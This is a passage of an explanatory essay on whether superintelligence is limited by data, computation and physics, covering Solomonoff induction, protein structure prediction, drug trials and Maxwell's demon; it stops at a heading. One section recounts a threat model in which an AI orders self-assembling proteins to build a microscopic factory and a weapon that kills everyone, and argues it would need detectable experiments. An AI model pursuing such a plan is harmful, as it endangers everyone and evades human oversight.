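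No computer can run AIXI, or even Solomonoff induction. Finding the exact weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data seen so far, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will finish. A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but Genewein and colleagues note that with brute-force versions, the computation needed for steady gains in intelligence grows very rapidly.

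The weights also depend on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. Building curved geometry into the language shortens the program for general relativity, while building in forces favours Newton's theory. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using an interpreter, a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of language stops mattering once there are enough data. Until then, an interpreter of 1,000 bits can change the odds between two theories by a factor of up to 2^1000, or about 10^301. Three frames of an apple may well provide too little data to outweigh the choice of language.

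*The Coherence Principle* (2026) tries to make the choice less arbitrary by favouring theories that fit structural rules already confirmed by experiment. One of its test cases is Einstein versus Newton, because the theory such a prior favours can change as physicists confirm new rules. General relativity was a natural next step for someone who already knew special relativity and the laws of electromagnetism, but a newcomer with a webcam would not know either.

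### What three frames show

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers one millimetre. An apple that starts to fall at the first frame has dropped 5 mm by the second and 22 mm by the third. The first two frames fix its position and speed. The video's only evidence of its acceleration is that the apple falls 11 mm further in the second interval than in the first. If positions are measured to the nearest pixel, that difference is 11 pixels, give or take two.

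At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's law by less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of 22 mm, the correction is about 1.5 × 10^-11 metres, less than the width of an atom. Even a perfect camera would not distinguish the two theories, since a very slightly stronger Newtonian pull would look the same. Both theories therefore predict the same pixels, and the video does not change their relative odds from the prior.

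titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published the most detailed critique of Yudkowsky's example in 2023. It takes the claim in a stronger sense than Yudkowsky's wording requires, namely that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. Many of its objections also bear on the weaker claim, because they concern how the theories would rank.

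One objection is that a falling apple does not suggest that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their gravity would move each of them only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than this gravity does. To explain the fall by attraction, the superintelligence would have to imagine an object outside the picture that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force.

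Even a reasoner that thought of attraction would not know how it varies with distance, because the apple barely changes its distance from the centre of the Earth. A webcam also cannot show the mass of the apple or the density of a blade of grass, so a wrong law could fit the video just as well if those unknown values were chosen to suit it. In the 18th century, Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal notes that nobody carries out an experiment like that by accident. More frames of the same scene would not replace such an experiment, because they would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

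titotal then revealed that the two pictures in the essay were fakes. The apple came from a computer animation and the grass from a project in the graphics program Blender, and neither used Newton's or Einstein's law of gravity. If a picture of an apple can come from a world without general relativity, it cannot prove that its own world has it.

Readers who defended Yudkowsky replied that a picture contains far more than the motion of one object. Real apples depend on chemistry and light, and so on deeper laws. Solomonoff's prior also penalises programs for being long but not for being slow, so a short program could simulate a whole universe, including any animators, and then pick out the picture. One reader guessed that the laws would fit in less than a kilobyte, while the images hold megabytes. Others objected that the laws would take few bits compared with the planet, the camera and the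 apple, which the program must also specify. Without a count of those bits, the defence shows only that an ideal reasoner might learn a great deal from a picture. No physical machine could carry out AIXI's search, which involves simulating entire universes.

### What Einstein had to go on

One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began with a similar idea. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts that he imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and concluded that someone inside could not tell acceleration from gravity. In Einstein's theory it follows automatically that all objects fall at the same rate, which is a coincidence in Newton's. Two apples of different sizes falling together would therefore give a very good mathematician some reason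 to think of curved spacetime, but would not reveal the rest of the theory, which is how matter curves it.

According to The Decoder, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that a language model could have come up with general relativity as Einstein did. Language models learn from the error between prediction and outcome, and in Einstein's day there was hardly any error to learn from. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on a hidden planet called Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system built to reduce errors would also have proposed a hidden planet. He thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions.

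Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty because it considers both explanations from the start. The hidden-planet explanation needs extra bits to specify the planet's mass and orbit. General relativity gives the drift of 43 arcseconds per century without adjusting anything to fit, as Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out. An ideal reasoner with the astronomical records of 1914 might therefore have favoured general relativity before astronomers used the 1919 eclipse to test its prediction that the Sun bends starlight by twice the Newtonian amount. If so, physicists already had enough data but lacked the theory. That supports Yudkowsky's view that people use evidence very inefficiently, but the evidence here was decades of precise telescope measurements.

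*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) illustrates Zahavy's argument with Max Planck, who, according to the paper, rejected classical physics because it predicted infinite radiated energy, not because of accumulated statistical evidence. This example is less convincing because Planck found his radiation formula in October 1900 while trying to fit new measurements.

### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry about today's AI systems, called the "abstraction barrier". The systems learn mostly from text and other human products, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. They may be able to recombine these concepts very well but not to form new ones from raw data. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, goes further and argues that computation cannot discover new basic concepts without an agent that experiences the world.

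To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but containing only science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but the thought experiment withholds both observations and concepts. Calculus needs no observations, so a model that failed to invent it would lack enough computation or intelligence. Electromagnetism rests on experiments with magnets and currents that nobody had yet done. Without those results, even AIXI could not determine which of many possible laws was true. A fairer test would supply the observations and withhold only the concepts.

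Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems might overcome this barrier by learning through interaction with the world. Large groups of AI systems might also achieve far more than people, even if no single system did. New concepts would still need to be tested against reality, and testing could go only as fast as the experiments.

### Models that have read only old books

Several groups have now built models like the one in the thought experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on texts published before 1931. The report includes a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (quoted by the developer Simon Willison).

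We can't use Talkie to answer that question, because its training data includes texts written up to 15 years after Einstein's theory. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that facts about the Second World War and the United Nations also got into the data, because old books pick up later prefaces and footnotes and libraries record wrong dates. Even one leaked footnote about curved space would invalidate a test of whether a model could discover the theory itself.

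In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) set an earlier cutoff and took more care. They removed library stamps and modern editorial notes from 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. To teach the model to answer questions, they used only answers built from the words of old documents. They then measured how much probability the model assigned to 2,344 historical events. It assigned less to events after the cutoff, while the probabilities from an ordinary modern model stayed fairly flat, which suggests that the filtering largely worked.

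The model is too weak to settle Hassabis's question, however. Only 0.13% of its training text came from the Royal Society's scientific papers, and on the harder set of a standard school science test it answered 27.9% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. Talkie scored 35.6%, and a modern model with four billion parameters scored 51.6%. Unfamiliar modern wording may explain part of the difference. But if a model that struggles with school science fails to find general relativity, that doesn't show whether the books of 1913 contained enough evidence.

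### Learning gravity from orbits

Simulated data avoid the problem of leaks, and researchers can make as much as they need. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. The formula made no sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but for little else.

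In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so it would learn to tolerate its own small errors. The network then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done in the 17th century. When Liu and colleagues also restricted it to the most recent positions, it stopped fitting ellipses and began to represent Newton's force.

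For an isolated planet, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force predict the same path, so prediction error on orbits did not favor either one. The network learned Newton's force when its memory was restricted. Without that restriction, a network had not learned it from 20 billion tokens of the same kind of observations.

Better design can also reduce the amount of data needed. In a simpler test with waves instead of orbits, Liu and colleagues found that the data needed for an equally good map of positions grew slightly faster than the number of bins. If their formula holds beyond the range they tested, using 128 bins instead of 7,000 would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100.

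But Liu and colleagues knew the answer in advance. They restricted the network's memory because Newton's law needs only the current position and the one before it to predict the next one. In Solomonoff's terms, they chose a reference machine on which that law is short. Someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess which restrictions to impose, and some restrictions would rule out the correct law.

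An earlier success has a similar weakness. Deccan Herald reports that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark generated data from 100 formulas in Richard Feynman's physics textbook and that their system recovered all 100. The data was already separated into the right variables, whereas Cavendish needed his cage to isolate them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that rediscovering a known law can show competence but not creativity. The strongest test is to give the system an unsolved problem and record its information and any human help before anyone knows the answer.

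Quantum gravity, the attempt to unite general relativity with quantum mechanics, is such a problem. On November 25, 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal he had developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the proposal gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities, and it reproduces both Einstein's equations at low energies and the formula for the entropy of a black hole. Reactions were mixed. The proposal's results show that it agrees with existing theory, but they can't show that it is true, since nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. Physicists already had string theory and loop quantum gravity, and Science 2.0 points out that they lack experimental evidence to choose between the candidates.

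## Developing a medicine: molecules, simulation and trials

Drug developers can do the experiments they need, unlike physicists, who cannot yet do those that would test a theory of quantum gravity. But the last experiment takes years because it follows a disease in living people. Before that, developers usually want to know the shape of the molecule the drug will act on. They also have to find a compound that fits it and learn how the body handles that compound. Different limits apply at each stage.

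### The shape of a protein

Most drugs act on proteins, which are chains of amino acids that carry out many of a cell's functions. Each chain folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does and what can attach to it. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme can refold without outside instructions, so its sequence of amino acids must determine its shape. Many larger proteins need helper molecules to fold efficiently, but Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, explains that the physics of the chain still determines the final shape. Biologists can read the sequence from DNA. The sequence and the laws of physics therefore provide enough information to work out the shape, just as an intercepted ciphertext is usually enough to determine a short key, but calculating the shape is difficult.

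In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how many shapes a chain could take. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 200 bonds that can rotate. If each can settle at any of three angles, the number of shapes is:

3^200 ≈ 3 × 10^95

A protein chain with about 3 × 10^95 possible shapes would need about 10^76 years to try them all at a trillion shapes a second. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) notes that Levinthal estimated 10^300 possible shapes for a typical protein, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds.

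The number of shapes is a poor guide to the difficulty because a protein doesn't fold by going through them one by one. If each bond's best angle didn't depend on the others, 200 × 3 = 600 trials would be enough. Real bonds do affect each other, but neighbouring amino acids quickly form small stable structures that guide the rest of the chain. Levinthal himself suggested this explanation.

### Measuring, simulating and predicting

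In a laboratory, the protein folds and researchers measure the resulting structure. They have to produce enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* notes that a protein can prove intractable at any of these stages. Determining a single structure takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). At that time, only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, and many entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

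A computer can instead calculate the forces between the atoms, move each atom slightly, and repeat. Each step covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. In 1998 Duan and Kollman simulated one microsecond of a 36-amino-acid protein fragment, which took two months according to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*. At that speed a millisecond would have taken about 170 years. Anton, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research built for such simulations, later reached a millisecond. But *Functional, pathogenic, and pharmacological roles of protein folding intermediates* puts Anton's limit at a few milliseconds for chains of nearly 100 amino acids, and most proteins of interest are considerably longer.

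A faster computer would not necessarily find a protein's right shape, because the formulas for the forces are approximate. Many proteins are only slightly more stable folded than unfolded, and *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* warns that even minor errors could make a wrong shape the most stable one in the simulation.

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Every two years, a competition called CASP tests such programs on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 competition, AlphaFold's median error for protein backbones was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure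 of a protein of 384 amino acids.

AlphaFold learned to do this from past experiments. DeepMind says it trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known structures, but Jumper and colleagues used only those released by April 2018, so the true number was probably somewhat lower. If each structure took six months to determine, 170,000 would represent 85,000 years of laboratory work.

The network also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do harm unless the other changes to match. Amino acids that tend to change together are therefore probably neighbours, even if they are far apart along the chain. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, while having more than 100 added little. They also tested the network without two large collections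 of sequences. Removing one lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale and removing the other lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1, because each collection could largely substitute for the other.

A real machine uses these data in place of a calculation it could not finish, so old experiments replaced computation as well as new experiments. A perfectly rational agent that knew the laws of physics would not need the data, just as it would not need a chess tablebase.

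AlphaFold needed more than data to become accurate, and a better program made much of the difference. The Protein Data Bank was open to DeepMind's competitors too, and Rothman reports that AlphaFold's first version had a median error of 6.6 ångströms in the 2018 competition. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes a copy of the improved program, trained on open data, that scored 73.8 on proteins from a later competition, against 74.6 for the original. The design reached as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time, so a modest shortage of training computation would have made little difference.

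Computation could still replace some missing measurements. Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict about 350,000 structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. The new network was considerably more accurate, even though the training used no new laboratory measurements.

John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, had earlier spent three years at D. E. Shaw Research. According to Rothman, he realised that he would probably never have so much computing power again, and turned to methods that needed less. Rothman calls AlphaFold "Kepler not Newton" because it predicts a protein's final shape without giving scientists general principles of how the protein reaches it.

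### Why chemists approximate

How a protein will react and how tightly a drug will bind to it depend on electrons as well as on the protein's shape. Electrons obey Schrödinger's equation, which physicists have known since 1926 but can solve exactly only for very small systems, because every electron repels every other.

An exact solution needs a value for every combination of places where the electrons could be. Suppose that we divide space into ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. One electron needs 1,000 values, two need 1,000 × 1,000, and N electrons need:

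1,000^N = 10^(3N)

Storing the wavefunction of the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt, on a grid with ten points per coordinate, takes 10^84 values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system with 1,000 electrons takes 10^3000.

The most popular way around this, density functional theory, uses only the total density of electrons at each point, which takes 1,000 values however many electrons there are. In principle the density determines the electrons' energy, but nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists approximate it.

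The computational physicist who criticised Yudkowsky's falling apple works on such calculations and has compared two approximations. LDA treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform soup. GW, a method that goes beyond density functional theory, represents their interactions in more detail. Doubling the number of electrons makes LDA about eight times as expensive and GW about 16 times. If LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and we ignore differences in constant factors, the times are:

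| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The physicist tests both methods on the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. The band gap determines the colour of an LED. LDA is often wrong by a factor of two or more. The full version of GW is much more accurate but is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. These calculations are also for ideal crystals. Even someone who could solve the equation exactly would need to know the impurities, temperature and pressure of a real block of silicon to predict its band gap.

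The physicist concludes that a superintelligence would often have to resort to experiments. The essay applies this to a scenario in which an AI emails an order for proteins that assemble themselves into a microscopic factory. The AI would have to predict both the proteins' shapes and how they respond to electrical signals and to their surroundings, and errors at one stage would carry over to the next. The plan ends with a weapon that kills everyone, and the physicist guesses there is a more than 99% chance that at least one step in the plan could not work without extensive experiments. Those experiments would take time, lead to mistakes and give people a chance to notice.

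The physicist says the 99% figure is only a guess, but exact calculation does take a lot of computing. That matters less if an AI can predict the answer without solving the equation, as AlphaFold does for protein shapes and AI weather models do for the atmosphere. *AlphaFold Meets Flow Matching for Generating Protein Ensembles* (2024) describes training AlphaFold further on simulations of 1,265 proteins, so that it learns to generate the range of shapes a protein moves through rather than one fixed shape.

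A neural network trained on approximate calculations can be no more accurate than those calculations. AlphaFold avoided this limit because it learned protein shapes mostly from measurements. Learned approximations are therefore most likely to suffice where laboratories have already measured many similar cases. They often have for an ordinary drug, but not for a microscopic factory of a kind that nobody has built.

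### From a target to a candidate drug

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically survive for two to four years after diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI software used the scientific literature and data from patients' tissue to rank possible targets. The top candidate was TNIK, a protein that nobody had studied as a target for this disease.

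A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, which was possible because other laboratories had already measured the protein's structure. Chemists then made the most promising molecules and tested them. The first rounds produced several that bound tightly to TNIK, but laboratory tests showed that the leading ones dissolved poorly, broke down too quickly in liver extracts and blocked liver enzymes that the body uses to process drugs. The team had to redesign them to fix these problems.

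Insilico took about 18 months to get from its target to a candidate ready for safety studies. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as typical. This comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because projects differ in difficulty and Insilico picked a target with a known structure.

### Four years of traffic

After this stage, Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, sets out the company's plans for the last large trial before it applies for approval. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks each. Enrolment began in September 2026, and if things go well the company expects approval by September 2030. The company's schedule implies the following delays:

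| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients at about 50 sites | 26 months |
| Treating the last patient and analysing the results | 13 months |
| Preparing the application | 3 months |
| Waiting for approval | 6 months |

Unlimited computation would speed up the analysis and the paperwork, which might save three or four months. Immediate approval would save six.

Enrolment is the longest delay. Under the plan, about 12 patients would enrol each month, or one per site every four months. Patients are not especially scarce, since the rate that Ren and colleagues cite implies that more than 20,000 Americans develop the disease each year. Insilico might finish enrolling in nine months with three times as many clinics, but it would have to pay for them and find the staff. This delay is physical in the sense that it comes from the company's limited means, though no law of nature requires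 it.

The 52 weeks of treatment are harder to classify because they are an information limit whose length depends on the speed of a physical process. An omniscient agent would already know whether rentosertib works and could decide whom to treat without a trial. Any other agent has to wait until the patients' lungs have changed to find out.

Law adds another delay. Even if the omniscient agent knew that the drug worked, it could not legally sell it until it had convinced a regulator, which would require the same trial. For this agent, the year would be a legal delay caused by the regulator's lack of information. Only the six months of review would be a purely legal delay, if the regulator insisted on them after seeing clear results.

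The trial also has to be large, because lung function varies a lot between patients. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread between patients ÷ average effect)^2

Suppose that patients' changes in lung capacity have a spread (standard deviation) of 250 millilitres. For the normal decline, we can use a trial of another drug, pamufetinib. HCPLive's *Pamufetinib Fails to Slow FVC Decline in Progressive Fibrosing ILD* (2026) reports that patients on standard treatment lost 63.6 millilitres in 26 weeks, or about 127 a year. The formula then gives:

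| New drug's effect | Length of trial | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the decline | 52 weeks | 250 |
| Stops the decline | 52 weeks | 60 |
| Stops the decline | 13 weeks | 1,000 |

Testing a drug that works twice as well takes a quarter as many patients. Shortening the trial to a quarter of its length takes 16 times as many, because the effect has had less time to build up. The figure in the last row is probably too high, since patients also differ less after 13 weeks. More patients can make up for a shorter trial, but enrolling so many also takes time.

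Earlier evidence cannot yet replace this stage. Pamufetinib had looked promising enough to justify a trial with 243 patients, but those on the higher dose lost 157.8 millilitres, more than twice as much as those on standard treatment. Rentosertib's earlier trial was encouraging, with patients on the highest dose gaining 98.4 millilitres on average. But the trial had only 71 patients, and AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators called for longer or larger trials.

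### Marginal returns to intelligence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, has proposed a general way to think about such delays. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and lists five factors that could limit them:

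- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better.
- People impose constraints, such as the laws on clinical trials, and resist changing their habits.
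- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei's "intelligence" includes both the quality of a program and the amount of computation available to it. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His framework therefore does not show which would help more, greater intelligence or far more computation.

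He expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but thinks that AI will increasingly find ways around them. For example, an AI might develop cell tests that replace animal experiments, or help improve the clinical trial system. He guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts that it could bring 100 years in one, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

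Zhavoronkov says that Insilico identified TNIK, the target of rentosertib, at the end of 2019, so approval in September 2030 would come nearly 11 years later. Even if the 18 months of discovery had taken no time, the project would still take more than nine years.

Amodei has two replies to this kind of arithmetic. The first is that AIs could work on many drugs at once, so the number of new drugs each year could rise even if each one took just as long. The second is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the formula for trial size supports this. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. But those trials were also fast because the virus was infecting many people, so differences between the groups soon appeared. Lung scarring develops more slowly, and a trial of even an excellent drug would need time to show that its benefits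 last.

His evidence that cleverer scientists would make more discoveries is mixed. He points out that a small number of researchers make many of the major ones, which suggests skill rather than luck. He also says that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. They did notice CRISPR's repeated DNA in 1987, but experiments confirmed its role in immunity only in 2007, so for much of that time they lacked information as well as the idea for the tool.

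Some readers raised the opposite objection, that Amodei expects too little. They argued that he imagines AIs only slightly smarter than the best people and gives no reason why progress should stop there. They said much smarter AIs might find ways around most of his bottlenecks, for instance by building robots that do experiments ten times faster. Amodei does expect AI to keep improving, but he thinks the other factors will limit what the improvement achieves. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI.

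The objection is stronger for laboratory work than for trials. Robots could make and test molecules around the clock, but patients' lungs would still scar at the same rate. To shorten the year-long trial, an AI would need an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts how patients will do much later. Amodei similarly thinks reliable markers may be what researchers studying ageing need most.

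Researchers can confirm such a marker only by comparing it with what later happened to patients. Stored samples from old trials would shorten the wait. But medicine has no collection for testing markers like the Protein Data Bank, which holds well over 100,000 solved protein structures in a standard form. A marker that works for one drug may also fail for another that acts differently. Insilico plans to measure proteins from the participants in its current trial to learn how rentosertib works and which other diseases it might treat.

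## Maxwell's demon: what information and computation cost in energy

A drug trial takes a year because the information has to come from patients' lungs. Information also depends on physics in a more basic way, because an agent has to store what it knows in some physical object. Physicists have calculated how much energy such a record can yield and how much is needed to erase it.

The subject began in 1867, when James Clerk Maxwell looked for a way around the second law of thermodynamics. Under this law, the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system never falls, so a gas at an even temperature never separates by itself into a hot half and a cold half. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, quotes the letter in which Maxwell imagined a being that does the sorting. Two vessels of gas, A and B, share a wall with a small hole and a weightless slide. The being watches the molecules and opens the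 slide to let slow ones from A into B and fast ones from B into A. A gets hotter and B colder, although the being does no work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference.

Maxwell thought only human weakness ruled this out: "Only we can't, not being clever enough." He treated the second law as a limit of information and skill rather than of physics. Most physicists now think no amount of cleverness would help, but they still disagree about why.

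### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to one molecule and one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. A single molecule bounces around in a box whose walls are at temperature T. The engine works as follows:

1. The agent slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on the left or the right.
2. The agent finds out which side the molecule is on.
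3. The agent attaches a weight to the partition so that the weight rises when the partition moves towards the empty side.
4. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and slowly pushes it to the end of the box. The molecule loses energy to the weight, and heat from the walls replaces it.
5. The agent removes the partition, and the box is as it was at the start.

The pressure of a one-molecule gas is kT/V, where V is its volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. *The Physics of Maxwell's demon and information* (2007) calculates the work by adding up the pressure as the volume grows from V/2 to V:

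work = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, so it would require more than 10^20 cycles.

An agent that skips the second step doesn't know where to attach the weight, and on average it gains nothing. One bit of information raises the work it can extract from zero to kT ln 2 with the same tools. Knowledge therefore seems to let an agent exceed a limit that the second law sets for everyone.

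The agent also has to use its knowledge well. Suppose that its reading of the molecule's position is right only 90% of the time. If it pushes the partition too far and the reading was wrong, it has to squeeze the molecule into a tiny space, which takes a lot of work. The average gain depends on where it stops:

| Share of the box given to the side where the molecule seems to be | Average work gained |
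|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.30 kT |
| 90% | 0.37 kT |
| 99% | 0.22 kT |
| 99.99% | −0.23 kT |

Stopping at 90% yields the most energy, 53% of kT ln 2, and a reading with this accuracy carries 0.53 bits about the molecule. An agent that places almost complete trust in the same reading loses energy because it uses the information poorly.

Koski, Maisi and colleagues built a version of the engine in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (2014). An extra electron hopped between two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin. A detector found which island it was on, and a quick change of voltage trapped it there. The researchers then slowly returned the voltage to its starting value, and the electron absorbed heat as it began to hop again. Over 2,944 cycles, they extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle. When the measurement and response were correct, the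 average was 0.9 kT ln 2. Without any measurement, the engine would have used 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle. These figures do not include the power that ran the detector.

### The cost of erasing a bit

If the demon gains no energy overall, some step in its operation must use up the energy it extracts. For decades many physicists thought this step was the measurement, for example because the demon needs light to see a molecule. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. This claim, known as Landauer's principle, led to a different answer.

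Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 by the same procedure in both cases. The cell could be in two states before and only one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Since total entropy can't fall, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this means that they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, he argues that a measurement need not dissipate any energy in principle. A blank memory cell can change to "left" or "right" to match the molecule's position, and because this destroys no information, the demon could undo it. But at the end of the cycle the cell still holds its record. The demon needs a blank cell to start again, and erasing the record takes at least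 as much energy as the bit yielded.

In *Partially Observable Szilard Engines* (2021), the memory is a second one-molecule box. Erasing it means compressing its gas to half the volume, which takes kT ln 2 of work, the same amount that the gas in the first box does by expanding. The two boxes produce net work only if the expansion happens at a higher temperature than the compression, as in an ordinary heat engine.

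A demon with spare memory can extract energy and put off the work of erasing its records until the memory is full. Blank memory is therefore a fuel, though a very weak one. A blank gigabyte would last eight billion cycles and yield about 2 × 10^-11 joules.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton proposed a way for the demon to reset its memory without using the energy that erasure requires. After finding the molecule on the right, the demon runs a routine that ends by changing its memory, known to hold "right", back to "left". After finding it on the left, the demon runs a routine that leaves the memory alone. Neither routine erases an unknown bit. Bennett replies that both routines return the demon to the same first instruction. Nothing in the demon then shows which routine it has just run, so joining the two paths is itself an erasure.

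### Measuring the cost

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (*Information and thermodynamics*, 2015) tested Landauer's principle with a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser held the bead in water at one of two neighbouring spots, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the spots, pushed the bead towards 0 by moving the water, and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's path to calculate the heat released, and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

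Slower erasures released less heat. The curve fitted to the average heat gives about 1.5 kT for a ten-second push and approaches 0.72 kT as the push gets slower, close to Landauer's limit of 0.693 kT. The average covers only the runs in which the bead ended at 0. Some individual runs released less than the limit because random kicks from the water happened to help. Szilard had compared nature to a casino in which a gambler can sometimes win but has no system that ensures a profit.

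*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a result consistent with Landauer's limit from an experiment on tiny magnets, which are closer to practical computer memory.

Erasing a bit faster takes more work, but a better procedure can offset part of the increase. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in the position of a small vibrating lever. Slow erasures of this bit came within 1% of Landauer's limit. For an erasure lasting about a thousandth of a second, a procedure found by machine learning needed a quarter of the work that a simple one did. For slow erasures, the two procedures needed about the same amount of work.

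### Proved or assumed?

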